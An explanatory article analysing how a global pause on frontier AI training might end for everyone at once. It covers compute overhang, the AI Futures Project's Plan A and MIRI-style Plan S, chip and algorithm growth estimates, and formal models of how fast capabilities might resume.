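# Ending a global AI training pause everywhere at once: race and compute-overhang risks

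## What would it mean for a global AI training pause to end everywhere at once?

A global AI training pause is a proposed international agreement under which countries would temporarily stop training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Supporters want the time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Most also expect training to resume eventually, and how it resumes matters. In a simultaneous restart, all countries and companies are allowed to resume on the same date, with the chips and methods they gathered during the pause, while a staggered restart allows some to resume before others. No global pause has ever been in force, so predictions about how one would end have to rely on formal models, scenarios and comparisons with other kinds of limits.

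### What a pause would forbid and allow

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network while an automated process adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Frontier training means training a model at or beyond the highest capability any developer has reached. Running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions or write software for them, is called inference. A pause would stop frontier training but not inference, so people could keep using the models they had when the pause began, and developers could keep training weaker ones.

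Perhaps the simplest proposal for a pause comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government could forbid companies to improve their best models, including unreleased ones, and enforce this by making the companies spend all their compute on inference. (Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI, or the number of operations they perform.) They wrote the rule for the US but think it would also work internationally. They regard it as a stopgap until regulators have rules under which training can resume.

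Under a rule like this, the data centres would stay busy, and their owners would still have commercial reasons to build more. Much of the hardware serving customers when the pause ends could start training a new model the next day.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

AI progress also depends on data, algorithms and skilled researchers, and a government could try to restrict any of these. Most proposals focus on compute because chips are physical objects, whereas an algorithm can be kept in a file or in somebody's head. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the AI Futures Project's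 material, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. He reports the group's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. That estimate is the forecasters' judgment, since nobody has tried to trace the chips.

Negotiators could also write a numerical compute limit into a treaty. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. Their ban would therefore apply well below the frontier and rule out new training runs on the scale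 of models that companies have already released.

A training run of 10^24 operations yields a better model each year, though, because researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of computing. Scher and colleagues accept this, and they would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

### Compute overhang

During a pause, chips and methods can keep improving while nobody may use them for frontier training. A compute overhang is the resulting stock of compute and methods that could raise capabilities quickly once the pause ends.

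On a chart of the best model's capability over time, the line climbs steadily before the pause and runs flat during it. When the pause ends, the line may jump abruptly to where it would have been without a pause and then follow its old course, in which case the pause delayed progress only while it lasted. Or the line may resume climbing at its old slope from where it stopped, with no jump, so that every later milestone arrives late by the full length of the pause.

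Simple algebra covers both cases and everything between them. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base date. Suppose the effective compute in the largest training run grew by a factor *g* each year before the pause. Suppose also that the pause lasts *D* years, and that during it the effective compute a developer could put into one run, if the law allowed it, grows by a factor *h* each year. On the first day after the pause, the largest possible run is *h*^*D* times the size of the largest run just before the pause. If *h* equals *g*, the largest run returns to its old trend. If *h* equals 1, because governments froze both chips and research, growth resumes from where it stopped. In general, if growth after the pause returns to its old rate, the lasting delay is *D* × (1 − ln *h* / ln *g*) years.

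In a hypothetical example, the compute available for the largest training run doubles each year before a three-year pause and grows 50 percent a year during it. The first run afterwards could be about 3.4 times as large as the last one before the pause, compared with eight times under the old trend. The lasting delay would be about one and a quarter years. The formula covers only inputs, not how soon developers could turn a larger stock of compute into a more capable model.

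### Three ways a pause can end for everyone

The most obvious way for a pause to end everywhere at once is for the agreement to set a fixed expiry date, when the prohibition lapses for all parties. Everyone knows the date years ahead, so companies can order chips and plan their first training runs to be ready for it.

Governments could instead tie the restart to a condition. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose holding back superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until developers can build it without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. A condition would keep training from resuming merely because time has passed. But somebody would have to judge whether the world had met it, and the parties who expect to gain most from a restart would have an interest in finding that it had.

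The remaining possibility is that the pause collapses because a government withdraws or its rivals catch it in a breakout, meaning that it has restarted frontier training before the pause was over. This restart would be unplanned but still simultaneous. Each party held back largely because it was assured that the others were not training either, and all of them would lose that assurance at about the same time. A party that broke out may have a head start of some months, but the others would all be free to train at once, with whatever they have accumulated and quite possibly without the inspectors or agreed rules that might have accompanied a planned ending. Even a government that favours a careful staggered restart has to think about a simultaneous one, because it may get one anyway.

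One forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or declining significantly within its first ten years. This is a personal judgment, and there is no record of AI treaties to check it against. The estimate also includes agreements that decay without ending, so the implied chance of outright collapse is lower. If the risk were the same every year, it would be roughly 7 percent a year, or about 29 percent over a five-year pause and 75 percent over twenty years. A colleague puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or threatening to, at around 20 percent, and considers breakdown the larger and more neglected problem. Alexander looks to arms control for precedent. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran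 lasted barely two years.

### Plan A

Plan A is one of two detailed proposals that recur in this debate. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) presents this scenario, written by six authors, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the scenario's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

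Under the proposal, compute keeps growing throughout the pause so that developers can use safer methods that need more computing for the same result. The proposal would hold back algorithmic progress instead, because algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Every added data centre would make a renewed race faster if the deal failed, and one co-author calls the added capacity dry tinder. The proposal includes arrangements for destroying the chips in that event.

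In Alexander's account of Plan A, only the years from about 2035 to 2040 are a pause in frontier training. The years from 2030 to about 2035 are a slowdown, with software progress held back while the frontier still advances. During the slowdown, companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise at the same rate and at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts, and set those AIs to work on making more powerful systems safe. Progress towards superintelligence resumes around 2040. Readers disagree about when the pause takes place, however. Semafor, a news outlet, describes the whole proposal as a temporary pause of frontier research, which would suggest a start around 2030.

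Plan A contains both a gradual joint advance, under the rising ceiling, and a later joint release from the pause. The release requires high confidence that the AIs are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue the aims people intend, and 2040 is a guess at when the world might reach that confidence. Alexander says the intelligence explosion (very fast, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do the AI research) comes soon after 2040 mainly for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs they had come to trust advised it. He is much less willing to wait before the world has such AIs, because a deal that takes too long may fall apart, hidden chips may eventually suffice for a dangerous project, and better technology may make such projects possible on ordinary university hardware. On this view, the world has a soft deadline of a decade or two to reach that confidence.

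### Plan S

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for a shutdown of progress towards superintelligence, and the group points to Scher and colleagues for a detailed version. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the training limits described above and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would check that monitored chips were doing permitted work. The AI Futures Project thinks the halt has to cover every country, because otherwise the pressure passes to whoever comes next. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before somebody else did.

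Plan S has no restart date. The halt lasts until superintelligence can be built safely. The coalition may change the training thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so a restart would presumably mean raising them. Because research stops too, the overhang should be smaller than under Plan A for a pause of the same length. There could still be some overhang, because the outline has authorities track new chips rather than stop their manufacture, and existing AI services would still need hardware.

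The greater difficulty is that a halt that may last for decades could collapse at any point during them, and one of Plan A's authors ranks Plan S lower for this reason. The group as a whole seems less settled, since it has also called Plan S a serious proposal that might turn out to be better. Much depends on whether safety research can make progress without more capable AIs to study and to help with the work. Plan A's authors think the research would go much faster with such AIs, while MIRI's researchers think the danger of building them outweighs the help.

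### Where things stand in December 2026

No global pause is in force, and none is close. Individual companies halted or delayed some work during 2026, but only on particular models or training runs. In September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping US–Chinese agreement to slow AI was unlikely and that there was more room for narrow cooperation on the worst dangers. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

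Even so, pressure from inside the industry has grown. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,224 signatories. They wrote that the world currently lacks the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reads it as a request for the means to coordinate later.

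Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further than the letter in one respect, because he wants AI companies to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He instead wants the law to make companies wait, among other things, perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Such a rule slows everyone continuously and never has to end on a particular day, so it largely avoids the problem of everyone restarting at once.

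The AI Futures Project replied within a day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but estimated, using the group's model, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He proposed that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate for something like Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

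## What builds up while training is paused?

The size of a compute overhang depends on how many chips and how much know-how people accumulate while frontier training is paused. Chips are easier to count than know-how.

### Chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was running, since a chip may take three to six months to go from sale to service. The stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

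Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* instead predicts that growth will slow from about 2.2 times a year today to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because chipmakers cannot get enough of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its figures may differ from Epoch AI's partly because it gives totals in gigawatts, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Even with this slowdown, it predicts that the world's AI data centres will grow more than tenfold by 2031.

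Plan A assumes much faster growth. Forethought, another research organisation, quotes its figures in a critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) until 2040, multiplying it by roughly 10,000 over the decade. Plan A's figures are judgments about a world in which both governments want the building to continue.

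Epoch AI and Europe 2031, by contrast, describe a world in which companies are free to train. A ban would remove one of the companies' reasons for buying chips, but those that sell inference would still want more hardware to serve their customers, so chip factories would still have buyers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by May the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent.

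At first, though, a pause would probably slow chip purchases without stopping them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of an AI company that spends 66 percent of its compute on research into more capable models. The figure is illustrative, but if real companies are similar, a ban would free many chips at once for serving customers, and orders for new ones might drop until demand caught up. Investors might also hesitate. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI argued that they prefer to expand in steps and see what each generation of models earns before paying for the next, and a pause would leave them without a new generation to judge by.

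Governments may also buy chips for non-commercial reasons. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a global prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand and hide them from inspectors. Official counts would miss these hidden chips.

### From serving customers to training

Most of the chips that serve customers can also train models. Dean and Larsen's proposal for slowing AI progress depends on this, because it has companies move compute from research to serving customers. In their example, research's share of compute falls from 66 to 20 percent, and a company could presumably reverse the change as easily. Companies can also rent large blocks of compute to each other. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the power of about 300,000 H100s, to its rival Anthropic.

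The main physical obstacle to using inference chips for training is the wiring between them. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a chip serving a customer mostly needs to send and receive text. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of a few. A company that built only for inference could therefore scatter small clusters across many places with low-bandwidth connections between them, which would be awkward to combine into one big training run.

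Governments could create this obstacle on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside, which could carry text but not training updates. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. That makes it attractive to a treaty's designers, but it also suggests that an owner could undo it fairly quickly once the treaty lapsed. Chips that can only perform inference would be a more lasting barrier, but engineers would first have to develop them.

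New data centres take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Some projects are much faster or slower. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site will probably take four or five years.

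For a three-year pause, this means the hardware available on the restart date would come mostly from orders placed in the first year or two. A data centre ordered in the last month of the pause would not be ready for the first training run after it. The estimate also makes Plan A's early growth look hard to achieve. Multiplying the world's compute by more than a hundred in three years would probably take new chip factories, and construction would have to start well before the pause began, unless AI and robots made it much faster.

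### Methods

Know-how is harder to measure. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over three years, those rates compound to a gain of between 27-fold and 216,000-fold.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress than even the bottom of this range. They trained small models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Because the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. Patel and Han warn that the main benefit of better designs may have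 been to make very large training runs possible, which tests on small models would miss. The experiment also excludes anything companies keep secret.

Progress from better data could continue under many kinds of ban, because engineers can collect, filter and clean text without training anything near the frontier.

The most striking recent evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss. Developers begin by pretraining a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the record, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast.

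This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains with more compute or better data, and OpenAI has now done so after a long gap. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and used spare compute. If so, the acceleration is partly a small, accidental overhang. gw offers this as the default explanation, not a certain one. The measurements are also somewhat unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

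### Would limiting compute slow discovery?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a pause that restricts compute might also slow the development of new methods. Two papers from 2025 differ on how large this effect would be.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used the original papers to estimate how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer, the design both models are based on, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, although researchers may need a lot of hardware to test them.

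Barnett counted how many of these innovations would have fitted under various compute caps. Limiting researchers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This may understate the effect. The count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so half of the innovations need not be half of the progress. Published papers also leave out most failed experiments, and often the expensive work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Requirements are also growing, about 2.5-fold a year for operations and 2.1-fold for hardware. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation that needs substantial compute would take 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's proposed treaty would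 allow for a single training run. But as Barnett points out, researchers facing a cap would learn to use compute more efficiently.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a model instead. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *E* the compute that goes into experiments. They assume that

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *β* and *λ* are positive constants. More experiments bring faster progress, but each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute than the last. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If compute for both experiments and training then grows half as fast, capabilities grow half as fast too.

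One paper measures AI capability by the length of software tasks that agents can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and if the trend continued, agents would manage month-long tasks in 2029. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, compute growth slows after about 2028, and the paper calculates that agents would then reach month-long tasks in 2033. If the agents had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years instead of four.

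The paper's evidence supports only part of this model. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Task length rose with training compute roughly as they expected. But the comparison doesn't show how compute affects research, because it doesn't vary the compute available for experiments. They also assume that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit progress, and they acknowledge that this is contestable.

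Both papers could be right if successful experiments are often small but researchers have to run a great many to find one. Limiting the size of each experiment would then slow algorithmic progress only a little, while limiting the total compute spent on experiments would slow it a lot. The effect of a pause would depend heavily on what researchers could do with the chips it freed. If companies had to spend all their compute on inference, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, *E* would fall to zero and the model would predict no algorithmic progress. If the pause banned only large training runs, companies could use the spare chips for smaller experiments, and *E* might rise.

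An intermediate case holds *E* constant. Suppose algorithms had been improving threefold a year and, purely for illustration, that *β* is 1. Three years at constant *E* would then improve them about 4.3-fold, compared with 27-fold on the old trend.

AI systems that do research make the labour assumption more important. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's investigation of Anthropic to argue that AI has probably at least doubled the company's rate of progress. Those systems would still exist during a pause, and developers could run more copies of them as the number of inference chips grew. If good ideas and careful choice of experiments can substitute for compute, methods could improve faster than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. Barnett thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few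 months, and that restrictions aimed at human researchers would work far less well once AI can do the research.

### What a cap on training runs leaves free

After pretraining, developers train a model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automated process strengthens whatever led to success. This post-training can add a lot of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that, apart from one larger model, almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

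A pause that limited only pretraining would still let developers improve models through post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that under such a limit companies would rely more on reinforcement learning and would use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Even under a stricter pause that forbade any improvement to the best models, developers could work out new post-training methods on weaker models and apply them to stronger ones after the restart, unless the pause also restricted research.

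Agent software is even harder to hold back. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools, edit files, run tests or divide a job among several copies of itself. Engineers can improve that program through ordinary coding and inference, without changing the model's weights. These improvements would be only partly an overhang, because engineers could use them straight away. Capabilities would rise gradually during the pause, and a new model trained afterwards could run in the improved software from the start.

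Plan A would also build up a stock of banned algorithms. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the banned techniques. If the ban ended for everyone together, every developer would have the same list of techniques to try. They might not get the full benefit immediately, because an idea that worked in a small experiment can fail in a large model, and nobody would have been allowed to test the banned ones at that scale. MIRI's treaty, which would prohibit the research itself, should leave a much shorter list.

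### A three-year pause in numbers

Suppose training is paused for three years while physical compute grows at Plan A's early rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. By the end, there would be 10^2.1, or about 126, times as much physical compute. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the low end of Barnett's range, they would contribute another factor of 27. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by about 3,400.

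| What happens during the pause | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow at Plan A's rate, algorithms improve | 126 × | 27 × | about 3,400 × |
| Chips triple each year, as in 2025, and algorithms improve | 27 × | 27 × | about 730 × |
| Chips frozen, algorithms improve | 1 × | 27 × | 27 × |
| Chips grow at Plan A's rate, algorithms frozen | 126 × | 1 × | 126 × |
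| Both frozen | 1 × | 1 × | 1 × |

Freezing the chips removes most of the build-up in this example, but the remaining 27-fold gain is still large. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. With Patel and Han's slower rate, the gain from algorithms would be about 6.7 times instead of 27, and the total in the top row would be about 840. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the total would be 27 million. That last figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, but it shows how imprecise the 3,400 estimate is.

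The multiples also include growth that would have happened without a pause, which developers would have used as it arrived. The multiples don't show whether using it all later would make capabilities jump.

### Why the whole stock is not one training run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. Each also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. The 3,400-fold increase would apply to the largest training run only if the largest run after the pause used the same share of the world's compute, for the same length of time, as the largest run before it.

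The share could well rise. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total triples. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20 percent of the total and, at that pace, hold about 40 percent after two and a half years. A company could also move chips from serving customers to training on the restart date, or train for longer. So the first run after a pause could be larger than the last run before it, even if governments had frozen both chips and research.

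Electricity supply could limit the size of training runs after a pause. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies might avoid needing that much power in one place by splitting a run across several sites, provided that the links between them are good enough and the methods work at that scale. MIRI's treaty would restrict research into such methods, so the size of the largest single site might still limit training runs.

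The total stock of chips is a better indicator of how many developers could train at once. If there were 126 times as many chips as when the pause began, a project that controlled 1 percent of them would have more than the whole world had at the start.

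## Would AI capabilities jump after the pause or resume at their old pace?

Accumulated chips and methods raise capabilities only when developers use them to build better AI systems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, describes two simplified models of how that might go, which match the two extreme cases sketched earlier. In the catch-up model, capabilities return to the curve they were on before the pause, while in the resume model, progress continues at its old rate from the point where it stopped. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but he doesn't know where.

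A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly. If governments raise a ceiling on training gradually, or keep a pause that nobody can evade, it matters little what developers could have done without the restriction.

A full catch-up could produce a very large jump. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that effective training compute had been growing more than tenfold a year, and that GPT-4, which could answer questions fluently, used 100,000 to a million times as much of it as the barely coherent GPT-2. The 3,400-fold gain in the earlier three-year example would cover roughly two thirds of that distance on a logarithmic scale. Under the resume model, the first new AI systems would improve on the old ones by about as much as people had come to expect in a year. Even under the catch-up model, the jump would not be immediate, because a very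 large training run takes weeks or months.

### Experience and feedback

Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only slightly weaker, capabilities depend almost entirely on compute, and a developer with enough chips could jump ahead by several years. If it would have been far weaker, methods, data and experience matter a great deal. After a pause, though, developers might already have the methods and data and lack mainly the experience, unless governments had frozen research too.

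Developers gain experience from intermediate training runs. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did a 10^27 run a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Engineers choose the settings for a large run by extrapolating from smaller ones, and some faults appear only at scale. A developer whose available compute had grown a hundredfold would have to extrapolate much further than usual.

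The need to do the intermediate training runs missed during the pause seems more likely to delay a catch-up than to prevent it. On the same cluster, a run one tenth the size takes about a tenth of the time, so developers could do the missing runs quickly, one after another. After a pause of years, this would delay them by perhaps months.

Developers would also have to find out which of their new methods work in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. In small tests, some innovations that depend on compute brought little benefit or made models worse. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements reduced pretraining loss by more when developers used more compute. During a pause, researchers confined to small models might discard such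 methods. After it, they might have a few disappointing months of testing, then rapid gains as they use the methods that work at scale in larger and larger runs.

A pause also loses the feedback that better models would have provided. Better models speed up research, earn money for the next training run, attract investors and talented staff, and generate usage data. Stein-Perlman lists these effects and concludes that they make a complete catch-up even less realistic than the missing experience alone would. He allows that frightening capabilities might have the opposite effect by turning the public or governments against further development.

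Most of this feedback would continue in a weaker form if companies could still serve customers. They would earn revenue and collect data from their existing models, but would miss the extra revenue and better research tools that stronger models would have brought. This loss should grow with the length of the pause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to study the waiting period that Amodei proposed for new models. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind what they would otherwise have had. After a three-year pause, that gap would be much larger.

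### Money and scarcity

Spending could also keep developers from returning to the old curve. Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. At one, a company can efficiently turn money into larger training runs, and capabilities depend only on training compute. At the other, spending on a run much larger than any before it buys almost nothing extra. He thinks the truth is in between here too.

A company that comes out of a pause with many inference chips has less need to raise money, because it has already paid for the hardware. But every chip it moves to training stops earning revenue from customers. If demand is strong, the largest training run the company is willing to do may be much smaller than its hardware allows. It may accept the lost revenue if its managers expect a better model to win the whole market.

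A shortage of compute might instead push capabilities above their old trend. Researchers who expect their compute to stay flat for years have more reason to look for efficient methods than researchers who expect it to double next year, and some of the methods they find may also work in large models. The first large training run after the pause would then produce a more capable model than a run of the same size would have produced without the pause.

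Stein-Perlman doubts that this effect is large. Companies already want better algorithms, and he sees no good reason why they would have left so many easy improvements unfound. He also doubts that people who specialise in scaling up training can readily switch to inventing new methods. Epoch AI, however, offers DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of how capabilities might advance with frozen compute, since US export controls restricted its Chinese developer's access to the best chips. The example is relevant but limited, because DeepSeek could learn from the published work of researchers with more compute, and under a global pause nobody would be ahead in that way. The savings that are easiest to find under a fixed compute limit may also not work in larger training runs.

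### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known argument for a large jump. She pointed out that most proposals for a pause restricted AI software but not the development of better hardware. Restricting hardware would be harder politically, because the same processors have many other uses. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately, and capabilities would rise abruptly.

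Belrose assumed a pause that left out some countries, but the hardware argument applies equally to a global one. Belrose also thought that ending the pause gradually would only partly help. If regulators released ten years of hardware improvement over the following three years, the computing power that developers could legally buy with a given budget would grow about 3.3-fold a year, compared with 1.3-fold if there had never been a pause. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out, since rivals outside the pause would be catching up and the restart date would be fought over politically.

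Cheaper hardware would make up for only a small part of the growth in training compute lost during a long pause. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, outpacing the fall in prices mostly because companies kept spending more. At that rate, the 16-fold gain from ten years of falling hardware prices equals a little under two years of growth. Even if developers used all of it on the first day after a ten-year pause, they would still be about eight years behind the old trend. The 256-fold gain after twenty years equals less than four years of growth.

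Belrose argued against expecting a fast takeoff without a pause because capabilities follow a power law in training compute, so returns diminish fairly sharply. Returns would also diminish after a pause, which weakens Belrose's argument for a jump in capabilities then. A 16-fold increase in compute would bring much less than a 16-fold increase in anything users care about.

But falling prices are only one possible source of overhang. Belrose's calculation leaves out buying more chips and discovering better methods, which raised effective compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands in the earlier three-year examples. The overhang argument is therefore strong against a pause that lets data centres and research keep growing, but weak against one that freezes both. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that slowing AI doesn't always create an overhang, because some ways of slowing it, such as making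 compute more expensive or restricting the spread of ideas, leave no stock for developers to use later.

### When AI does the research

So far, extra compute has mattered mainly because it allows a larger training run. Once AI systems do much of the research, extra compute also speeds up all the work after that run. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) explains that a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel.

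The economist Li Gan has put this into a formal model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that capability *F* rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

where *K* is a company's compute and *x* is the share it spends on capability research. The function *φ*(*F*) gives the research productivity of a model with capability *F*. The exponent *ε* determines how much faster research goes with more compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research.

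In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better models make it another ten times as fast, or about 28 times in total. Progress is slow at first, and the upper half of the capability range takes only the last three months. The 18 months is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan assumes both the tenfold gain and the exponent that relates compute to research speed.

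Suppose developers stop for a year at the beginning of this period while compute keeps doubling every six months. When they resume, research is twice as fast as it was before, and Gan's equation gives 11 months for the remaining progress instead of 18, so the final milestone comes about five months late. After a five-year pause, the same progress takes about one month, and the milestone comes roughly three and a half years late.

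This fits neither of Stein-Perlman's models very well. Capabilities start from where they stopped, as in the resume model, but then rise much faster than before. The pause still delays the most powerful systems by years, but it leaves people less time to study moderately stronger systems before then. The calculation leaves out any methods that researchers discovered and stored up during the pause, which would shorten that time further.

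Companies would partly choose how fast capabilities climb after the pause. Gan shows that a company starting a year late can follow the original 18-month path exactly with an eighth of its compute in capability research, instead of the half it would have needed without the delay. Companies still racing would have little reason to leave the freed compute unused.

### How much faster would an intelligence explosion be?

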